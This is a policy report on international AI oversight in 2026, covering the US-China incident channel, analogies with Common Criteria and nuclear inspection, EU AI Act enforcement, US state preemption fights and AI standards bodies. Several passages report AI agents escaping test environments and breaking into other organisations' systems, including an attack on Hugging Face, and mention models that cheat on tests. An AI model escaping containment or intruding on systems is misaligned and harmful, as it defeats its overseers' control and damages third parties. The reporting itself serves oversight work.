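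The first agreement, on 20 September, was more modest. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to a formal AI dialogue with an "incident line" for safety emergencies. Bessent said the two sides would next discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers. The Arizona Daily Star quotes him naming uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their Washington summit that week. Both governments announced the incident channel on 26 September. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups more than anything the leaders had settled. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

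An incident channel can be useful between governments that distrust each other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes a scenario in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A prompt warning would help because the recipient could check its own networks for the intrusion, even though it could not check the sender's intentions in the same way.

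The channel also needs an agreed definition of "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. If the Americans count only escaped agents and the Chinese also count stolen models, each could feel misled when the other stays silent.

Testing became part of the public plan on 10 November, in remarks Bessent prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, the Chinese foreign ministry had mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

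Two governments can exchange testing practices and still be far from accepting each other's results. In the acceptance model, better methods reduce honest mistakes. If they cut the share of unsafe models that the test misses from 10% to 5%, the chance that a model with a suspect pass is unsafe falls only from 2.8% to 2.7%. The receiving government would still retest, though it might have better tools for doing so, and each government could learn how the other scores a model that cheats.

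The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

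The evidence for that agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds still formally counts as a human taking part in the decision.

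On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that nobody gave details of their content, timing or application. At the same press conference, Trump said that whoever wins in super intelligence wins, a remark quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That matches what Bessent said in May.

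The next opportunity is the G20 summit, due on 14 and 15 December near Miami, according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). Officials expect the two presidents to hold a fourth meeting there. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees room for more discussion, but told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

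Specialists outside government have already agreed on more than this. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices after nearly two years of work. They want militaries to test systems in conditions as close as possible to real use and to identify catastrophic errors in advance. They also suggest standards, which the new channel lacks, for investigating "high consequence incidents". The experts could not commit their governments, and two armies could follow most of the practices without ever showing each other a result. But military AI testing is more sensitive than most civilian testing, so an equivalent list for civilian models should be achievable.

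### Common Criteria and the limit on recognition

For decades, governments have had to decide whether to accept each other's evaluations of security products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating these products. In 1998 the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany agreed to recognise certificates issued under it. About 30 countries now take part in the agreement, but China does not.

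A manufacturer first writes a security target, which states what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that target. The national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept, including those that don't issue certificates themselves. As a check on the issuers, experts from other members periodically assess each certification body and follow some of its work.

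The standard has seven assurance levels. They measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a level 4 product is not necessarily more secure than a level 2 product. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they reduced the general limit to level 2, but kept recognition up to level 4 for products evaluated against detailed requirements that experts from several members had written together.

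A deeper evaluation can be harder for another government to trust because it relies more on the laboratory's judgement, and two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same product. Detailed common requirements leave less to judgement. A smaller group of European countries, which trusted each other more, recognised smart-card certificates up to level 7 under a separate agreement. Members of the wider arrangement can also decline to rely on a certificate when a product will protect classified information.

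The result is roughly what should happen according to the acceptance model. Governments accept foreign results when the loss from a mistake is moderate and the test is routine, and do their own testing when secrets are at stake. A similar agreement for AI could start with automated benchmarks run according to the International Network's guidance. Agent tests might follow once members had written common requirements for them. Hacking and biological tests would probably stay outside the agreement for a long time, which is a serious limitation because foreign authorities need those results most.

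Common Criteria certificates also share a weakness with the Illinois audit. The company writes the target, so a certificate proves only that the product does what the company claimed. Each certificate applies to one version of the product, but a developer may change a model's filters or system prompt several times in the months after certification.

### Nuclear inspectors

A single mistake with nuclear material could be catastrophic, so the acceptance model would predict that governments check everything twice, and they nearly do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. When it took on this role, several European countries already had inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and did not want a second set.

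Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's inspections but must be able to reach its own conclusions. This led the two bodies to duplicate a lot of work in the early years. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and divide tasks so that, where possible, one inspector did each job. An AI institute could similarly use another institute's raw logs, run a few tests itself and then reach its own conclusions.

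Brazil and Argentina both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither fully trusted the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Later that year they signed an agreement with the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions.

Choosing inspectors from the rival country guards against favouritism. An Argentine inspector has no reason to pass a Brazilian plant that should fail, so in the acceptance model a pass from that inspector is as good as one from the honest tester. A rival may instead raise false alarms, but the IAEA's presence reduces that risk.

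Inspectors can also do their work without seeing everything. In 2004 Brazil refused to show the IAEA the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The compromise let inspectors check the pipes and connections around the machines while the centrifuges stayed behind panels. They could verify how much uranium went in and came out, and how enriched it was, without learning how the centrifuges worked. Testing an AI model through its interface is a little like this, since testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

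But the parallel with the United States and China is weaker than it looks. Brazil and Argentina were already reconciling when they set up ABACC. Their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and both countries had returned to civilian rule. The United States and China are still competing for a lead in AI that Trump describes as decisive, and an American inspector inside a Chinese laboratory could learn more than a glance at a pipe would reveal.

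Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical material. They take the amount a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a gap of that size is a reason to investigate. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so no comparable gap appears. This kind of accounting would work better for chips, because an inspector can count them and a chip cannot be in two data centres at once.

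## Enforcement through market access, penalties and relocation

Inspectors can find out that a developer skipped a safety test, but they cannot impose consequences. For that, a government needs the power to penalize the developer or bar it from the market.

### Why some rules need a penalty

In the coordination game between two blocs, neither wanted to leave a common standard once both used it. A shared file format for test results is stable for the same reason. A laboratory that switches to a private format only makes its own results harder to use, so nobody has to enforce the shared format.

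A duty that delays a release is different. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend a month on safety tests before launching a model. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| A skips | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and get 8 each, although they would get 10 each if both tested. Talking first helped the two blocs but does not help here, because each developer would gain by breaking a promise to test. An expected penalty of more than 2 would make testing the better choice for both. If the authority catches one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 8.

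Developers have their own reasons to fulfil some safety duties, such as guarding their models' weights, which a thief could pass to a competitor. Competition puts the most pressure on duties that delay a launch. In October, Virkkunen said competition had become so fierce that companies might release products without enough testing, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She has an interest in saying so because she is responsible for enforcing the rules, but SecureBio's four days with Astra fit her description.

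### What a European fine can deter

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a fine that large could ruin a start-up with sales of €50 million.

Suppose our Californian developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and each month of delay to a new model costs it €300 million worldwide. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the developer had to choose between delaying the launch everywhere by a month and breaking the rule, the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying the maximum were above 50%. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger threat, because three months without European customers would cost €1 billion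 in sales.

Both penalties work best against a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. A Chinese developer that gives away an open-weight model may have little European income to lose and no European assets for a court to seize. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

### The conditions for a Brussels effect

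The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto version, companies find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe, so they follow the European rule worldwide. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rule into their own laws.

A recent de facto case is the iPhone's charging socket. After the EU required USB-C, Apple adopted it worldwide starting with the iPhone 15, although it could have kept its Lightning socket elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues note that no other government had a strong preference for Lightning. They list five conditions for the effect: a large market, a regulator with the capacity to enforce its rules, a strict rule, an inelastic target and an indivisible product. Roughly, a target is inelastic if it cannot escape the rule by moving, and a product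 is indivisible if companies cannot cheaply make separate versions.

The EU's market is large, but size alone does not keep companies in a market. Google and Meta withdrew services from China, which has about three times the EU's population, rather than accept its rules.

Regulatory capacity is a weaker point. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission later sent safety questions to about ten companies, which leaves fewer than four staff for each. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The office can also hire outside experts for evaluations.

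European rules are stricter than American ones, but the EU can soften them. In July 2026 it postponed its requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone those for general-purpose models. A company deciding whether to redesign a product worldwide might therefore wait to see whether the European rule lasts.

The AI Act is fairly hard to avoid by relocating, because it covers developers who sell to European customers from abroad. Training is easier to move, along with the copyright questions it raises.

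### Whether a model is divisible

AI models only partly meet the last condition. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, but a developer can easily change how and when it offers the same model there.

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Securing the weights | No, because a thief could use a copy from any data centre |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Only partly: the results apply everywhere, but launches elsewhere need not wait for them |
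| Reporting incidents | Yes, unless another government also requires a report |
| Filtering answers and removing features | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Delaying release | Yes |

This gives our developer a cheaper option than breaking the rule. It could launch elsewhere at once and spend the month testing before launching in Europe. The delay would cost it €60 million instead of €300 million, so even at a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would roughly equal the gain from cheating. European law would be easier to enforce, but it would no longer slow the launch anywhere else. The tests might still help foreign customers if they exposed a fault that the developer then fixed for everyone.

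Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. In 2024 Apple launched new AI features on American iPhones about five months before European ones, and Meta did not offer Europeans its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Lancieri and colleagues cite both companies as evidence against an easy Brussels effect. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta was in a dispute over training on Europeans' data. The cases show that regional release is practical, but they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to safety duties, because neither company was avoiding a test for dangerous capabilities.

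The United States also shows little sign of a de jure effect. New York took its definition of a frontier model from California, not the EU, and Illinois can accept only federal rules in place of its own. Colorado's 2024 AI Act resembled the EU's in putting duties on high-risk uses, but in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

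### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a better test of whether developers will accept European safety rules. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

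Meta therefore has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way, as xAI does for copyright and transparency. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which was the most likely to slow a launch, and rejected the other two, so safety testing was apparently not its main objection.

Signing the code also requires less change from developers than it may seem to. Most large developers already had safety policies, and the code lets them set their own risk thresholds. The signatures are therefore better evidence that American companies will put their existing practices into a European format than that Europe has changed those practices.

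### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 leading developers, some of them Chinese, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. About ten with the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 had to answer questions on copyright and training data. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. If developers follow this guidance for models they sell worldwide, European methods could spread without any fines.

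Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information", while the German news agency dpa called the requests binding. The Act supports dpa's description because it allows fines for ignoring such a request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The hardest case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formal requests asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

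Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of the EU AI Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escaped agents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

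Both positions have some support in the text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on a real company's servers happened in real conditions. But that phrase more naturally describes a trial the developer planned. The lawyers' reading would leave a serious gap, because a developer that had not started selling its model would owe the AI Office nothing even if the model damaged European companies. Threatening to close the European market would also do little to deter a developer that meant to keep the model in-house.

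On 6 November, three months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still collecting facts. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them happened in Europe. Several news reports had already called the case an investigation, but Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO.

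Since 2 December, the EU has also banned placing on its market any AI system that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. App stores and search engines have a lot to lose in Europe, so regulators can pressure them more easily than an anonymous app maker. The same approach might work against a developer of open-weight models with no European business, if regulators pressure the companies that host its files.

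### American opposition

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position allows deals between governments but not an outside body that could bind American companies.

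The United States has also threatened to retaliate against European enforcement. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes or regulations that they could face additional tariffs and restrictions on American chips. That December, his trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in return for EU measures against American companies. The complaints were mainly about taxes and rules for online platforms, but the same threat could apply to a fine under the AI Act.

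The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion in duties if trade did not fall. That is more than eight times the maximum fine on our developer. American importers would pay some of the duties, and Washington might not carry out the threat, but European exporters would have good reason to lobby against a large fine. The threats did not stop the Commission from questioning American developers in August, but a fine or a market restriction would be a harder test of its resolve.

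### Washington and the states

The federal government is also trying to stop American states from enforcing their own AI rules, but Congress has so far refused to help. Broadband Breakfast recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration then turned to measures that did not need a vote. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority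 to override state law.

These measures can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its Act before a judge had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought over it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's HB 286 died after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", although a House committee had approved it without dissent. It is hard to know how much the pressure contributed in either case. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology industry had asked for a veto.

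Congress has considered several ways to limit state AI laws. In June 2026, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The pair's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred new state duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

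*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious draft, in which Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The draft would give the United States power over its own market comparable to the EU's.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour limit would survive, but another state's 30-day limit would not. The comparison would be harder if a state required fast reports but no audits, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

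Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, warns that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, according to Keith. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the state rules cost.

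The state laws will probably stand for some time. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to block a broad federal override of the state laws, but Democrats cannot pass their own version without Republican help, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

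### Moving to a more lenient jurisdiction

A company that dislikes a rule may be able to avoid it by moving. Lancieri and colleagues model this as a three-step game. First, a government regulates what happens on its own territory. The company then complies, leaves the market or evades the rule, which in their model means moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

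Google Books illustrates the second step. Google scanned the books in the United States, where its fair use defense succeeded, and then offered the service to Europeans. EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning. An AI developer could try something similar by training outside the EU. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers such training.

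A US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, so Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which required American companies to produce data wherever they kept it.

A government with lenient rules may encourage companies to relocate there, because it gains jobs and taxes while other countries bear some of the risk. Ireland attracted technology companies to the EU in this way, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives.

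United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to places with weaker safety rules, but names none that has done so. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, even among companies that sell digital products, partly because companies expect governments to close any gap they exploit.

Frontier developers would often gain little by moving. Our Californian company would have the same European duties if it trained its next model in Nevada or Dubai, because those duties depend on where it sells the model. It would also need chips, electricity and specialised staff there, and American export rules limit where it can put large clusters. China's draft export controls could create a similar barrier for Chinese developers.

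The clearest case of relocation so far was a response to export controls on chips, not to safety rules. Chinese developers rented restricted American chips in data centres abroad, and the US government then extended its controls to those data centres, as the model predicts. This suggests that developers will move computing work abroad when the gain is large enough. Safety duties have so far burdened them much less than losing access to the best chips.

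A developer can also avoid some duties by using its strongest model only inside the company. This is easier than relocating and harder for a foreign government to notice.

### Four possible outcomes

When several governments regulate at once, the result depends on how much their preferences differ and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere. The last column of the table below matches Lancieri and colleagues' four outcomes with events in AI oversight.

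| Outcome | When it arises | Their example | Nearest case in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | State laws with different deadlines for reporting incidents |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Merger review | The International Network's testing guidance |
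| One regime imposed | Companies prefer a single product, and other governments do not insist on laxer rules | USB-C | American developers signing the EU code |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content rules that drove Google and Meta from some countries | Chip controls and China's resistance to American chips |

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI will produce full harmonisation or a Brussels effect, because governments consider leadership in the technology too important to let others set the rules. Splitting the market also looks less harmful for AI than for social media. A social network loses much of its value if foreign friends cannot join, but a chatbot works just as well when people abroad use a different one. Splitting the market does hurt AI development, because a company with fewer customers has less money to spend on training.

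The forecast is more accurate for chips than for safety testing. Governments have fought hard over who gets computing power, while several American developers accepted a European safety code with little resistance. The code has placed little burden on them so far, and they could withdraw their support if the European Commission tried to keep a profitable model off the market.

The paper acknowledges that broad harmonisation could become possible if governments agreed that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. In response to the escape of AI agents in 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed only to an incident channel, which neither government can use to penalise a developer.

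## Standards bodies and alliances of states

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as encrypting a wireless signal or checking training data for errors. It carries no penalties when a committee first publishes it, and companies can ignore most standards, but a law can attach consequences to one. Governments that would never adopt each other's laws often use the same standard. American, European and Chinese engineers still write AI standards together, even as their governments join separate alliances.

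### How a standard is made

Many international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, has existed since 2017 and has an American secretariat. The members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and both the American and the Chinese bodies take an active part. A text usually goes through five stages:

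1. **Proposal.** A national body suggests a project. Two-thirds of the active members that vote must approve it, and a handful of them must promise experts.
2. **Working draft.** Those experts write the text. Most of them work for companies, universities or governments.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, and the experts revise the text until no important opposition remains.
4. **National vote.** The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the active members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
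5. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a final vote under the same rule.

If 40 active members vote on a draft, with 29 in favour and 11 against, the draft fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it, even though more than two-thirds are in favour. No single country can block a standard on its own. China's WAPI failed in a ballot of this kind.

### Where a government can steer, delay or leave

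A standard is easiest to influence at the start, because later votes are mostly on a text that the first drafters shaped. China has registered nearly 400 experts with ISO bodies, according to ITHome's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*. This figure reflects how much effort China is making but doesn't measure how often its experts prevail.

A national body can easily delay a standard by sending a long list of technical comments, because the drafters have to deal with each one. Even without obstruction, a project often takes about three years. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period, so a detailed standard for testing agents could be out of date on the day it appears.

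A country can also ignore the finished standard or rewrite it for domestic use. World Trade Organization rules limit this by requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. But these rules cover goods, and it is unsettled how far they apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

European countries have less freedom to depart from a shared standard. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as Britain, Serbia and Turkey. Once they approve a European standard, every member must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They often take over an ISO or IEC text word for word, so a country that opposed a text in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, may still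 have to adopt it.

### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for a particular law. When a standard is ready, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Citation gives the standard its legal effect. According to a Commission standardisation request, Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements to the extent that the system follows a cited standard covering them.

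The standard itself stays voluntary, but most companies would choose to follow it. Suppose our Californian developer sells recruitment software in Europe. If it follows the cited standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the developer has to prove that its own method is good enough.

The EU keeps several ways to control the outcome of standard-setting. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite only parts of it, and a member state or the European Parliament can object. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write common specifications. A foreign company can still influence the text by having a European subsidiary join a national committee, but it cannot decide what the Commission cites.

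### How far the European AI standards have got

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC published the first resulting standard, EN 18286, in 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, check and maintain its AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Companies that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires such procedures (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

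Other standards are further behind. The logging standard and one other were still drafts in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the EU postponed its high-risk rules, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

CEN and CENELEC are under pressure to work faster. In October 2025 they allowed some delayed AI standards to skip the last formal vote if an earlier one was positive. Working faster can reduce scrutiny, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

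EN 18286 would help our developer sell recruitment software, but it does little for frontier models. For example, it does not describe how to test a general-purpose model for hacking skill. The Act lets the developer rely on the code of practice for that until a suitable European standard exists. Whoever writes that standard will therefore have considerable influence over the European regime.

### The data-quality standard that China led

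On 24 November 2026, Chinese officials announced that Europe had adopted an international AI standard developed under Chinese leadership. The Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) quoted Fan Kefeng, of a Chinese standards institute, as saying that EU bodies had made it an important technical reference for assessing compliance. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa repeated the claim and identified the standard as Part 4 of a series on data quality.

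The standard exists and has been adopted, but the announcement gets the date and the legal weight wrong. ISO and IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, in July 2024. CEN approved it on 18 May 2025, 18 months before the press conference, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025). CEN and CENELEC took it over without modification, and their members had until November 2025 to adopt it.

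Hardly anyone seems to have found ISO/IEC 5259-4 controversial. The European consultation ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025, and a Lithuanian listing of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) shows no comments. DIN, the German standards body, lists a German, a European and an international committee as responsible for the same text. Serbia published an identical version on 30 April 2026, according to ISS's *SRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2026* (2026), 21 months after the original.

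The claim about compliance is much weaker. The Estonian standards catalogue, EVS (2025), lists no directives or regulations linked to the Chinese-led standard, whereas iTeh's entry for the draft prEN 18282 links that draft to the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have also been writing a separate dataset standard for the Act. A company may well use the Chinese-led standard to organise its work, and an assessor may find the resulting records useful, but following it gives the company no legal presumption of conformity in Europe.

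The standard's content also helps explain why adoption was easy. It describes how to plan, collect, label, check, improve and dispose of data for training and evaluation, but does not prescribe particular services, platforms or tools. Two companies could both follow it and end up with data of very different quality.

Even so, the case is good evidence that standards bodies can agree on technical work despite political disputes between their governments. European standards bodies accepted a Chinese-led text on its merits, or at least without much objection, while their governments were arguing with Beijing about trade and technology. But nobody asked those bodies to rely on a Chinese test result, so the case does little to show that they would accept one.

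### More shared texts, and some Chinese ones

China leads many other projects. Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* reports that 29 cover general subjects, such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses, such as smart cities. China has also worked with other countries on an international guideline for generative AI risks, including deepfakes and poisoned models. On 1 December, China's standards authority said that ISO and IEC had approved its proposed project on data management, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc khởi động dự án tiêu chuẩn quốc tế*. British, Canadian and South Korean experts are taking part in that project, although their governments belong to the International Network, of which China is not a member.

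National Business Daily (2026) reports that China has a separate plan to translate 78 national AI standards into 12 languages, and that it has published 15 in foreign languages, including English, Khmer and Lao. The standards cover subjects such as AI agents, smart devices and machine vision. The government says the 15 already published help reduce certification costs for Chinese companies that sell models and computing abroad.

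China's work at ISO and its standards work with individual countries could have opposite effects on fragmentation. American and European bodies can amend or vote against a project that China takes to ISO, but they have no say when Laos adopts a translated Chinese standard. China has started joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia and signed a standards memorandum with Russia. A country with few AI engineers may reasonably prefer a ready-made standard to writing its own, and once its laboratories have learned to use it, switching will cost money. But China also has regular contact with the EU's AI standards committee, so it is not abandoning the wider system.

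Chinese and American companies can also be certified under the same standard. In March 2026 Huawei received a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) reports that SGS, a Swiss company, did the audit, which covered nearly 100 sites. Anthropic announced a certificate under the same standard in January 2025. Customers can therefore make one narrow comparison between the two companies, since both have management procedures that an outside auditor accepted.

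A European regulator would need more, because Article 17 concerns procedures for making a regulated product safe, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general. The Commission has cited EN 18286, not ISO/IEC 42001, so Huawei's certificate does not give the company the presumption of conformity under Article 17, although some of the same records would probably be useful. The requirements are therefore divergent, in the sense used earlier. China Economic Net, a state-linked outlet, says that getting certificates and test reports recognised abroad remains an obstacle.

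Singapore is campaigning for an international standard for testing generative AI (Computer Weekly, *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*). It is well placed to lead because it belongs to the International Network and also deals comfortably with China. A testing standard could do more for shared evidence than another management standard, provided it specifies enough of the test procedure. If it let each laboratory choose its own harness and way of counting attempts, two laboratories could both comply and still report scores as far apart as those on ARC-AGI-3.

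### The International Network and WAICO

Governments have also formed their own groups, including the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed its present name, which omits "safety", according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became the coordinator. The new name reflected a shift towards measurement, which is probably easier for governments to agree on than what counts as safe.

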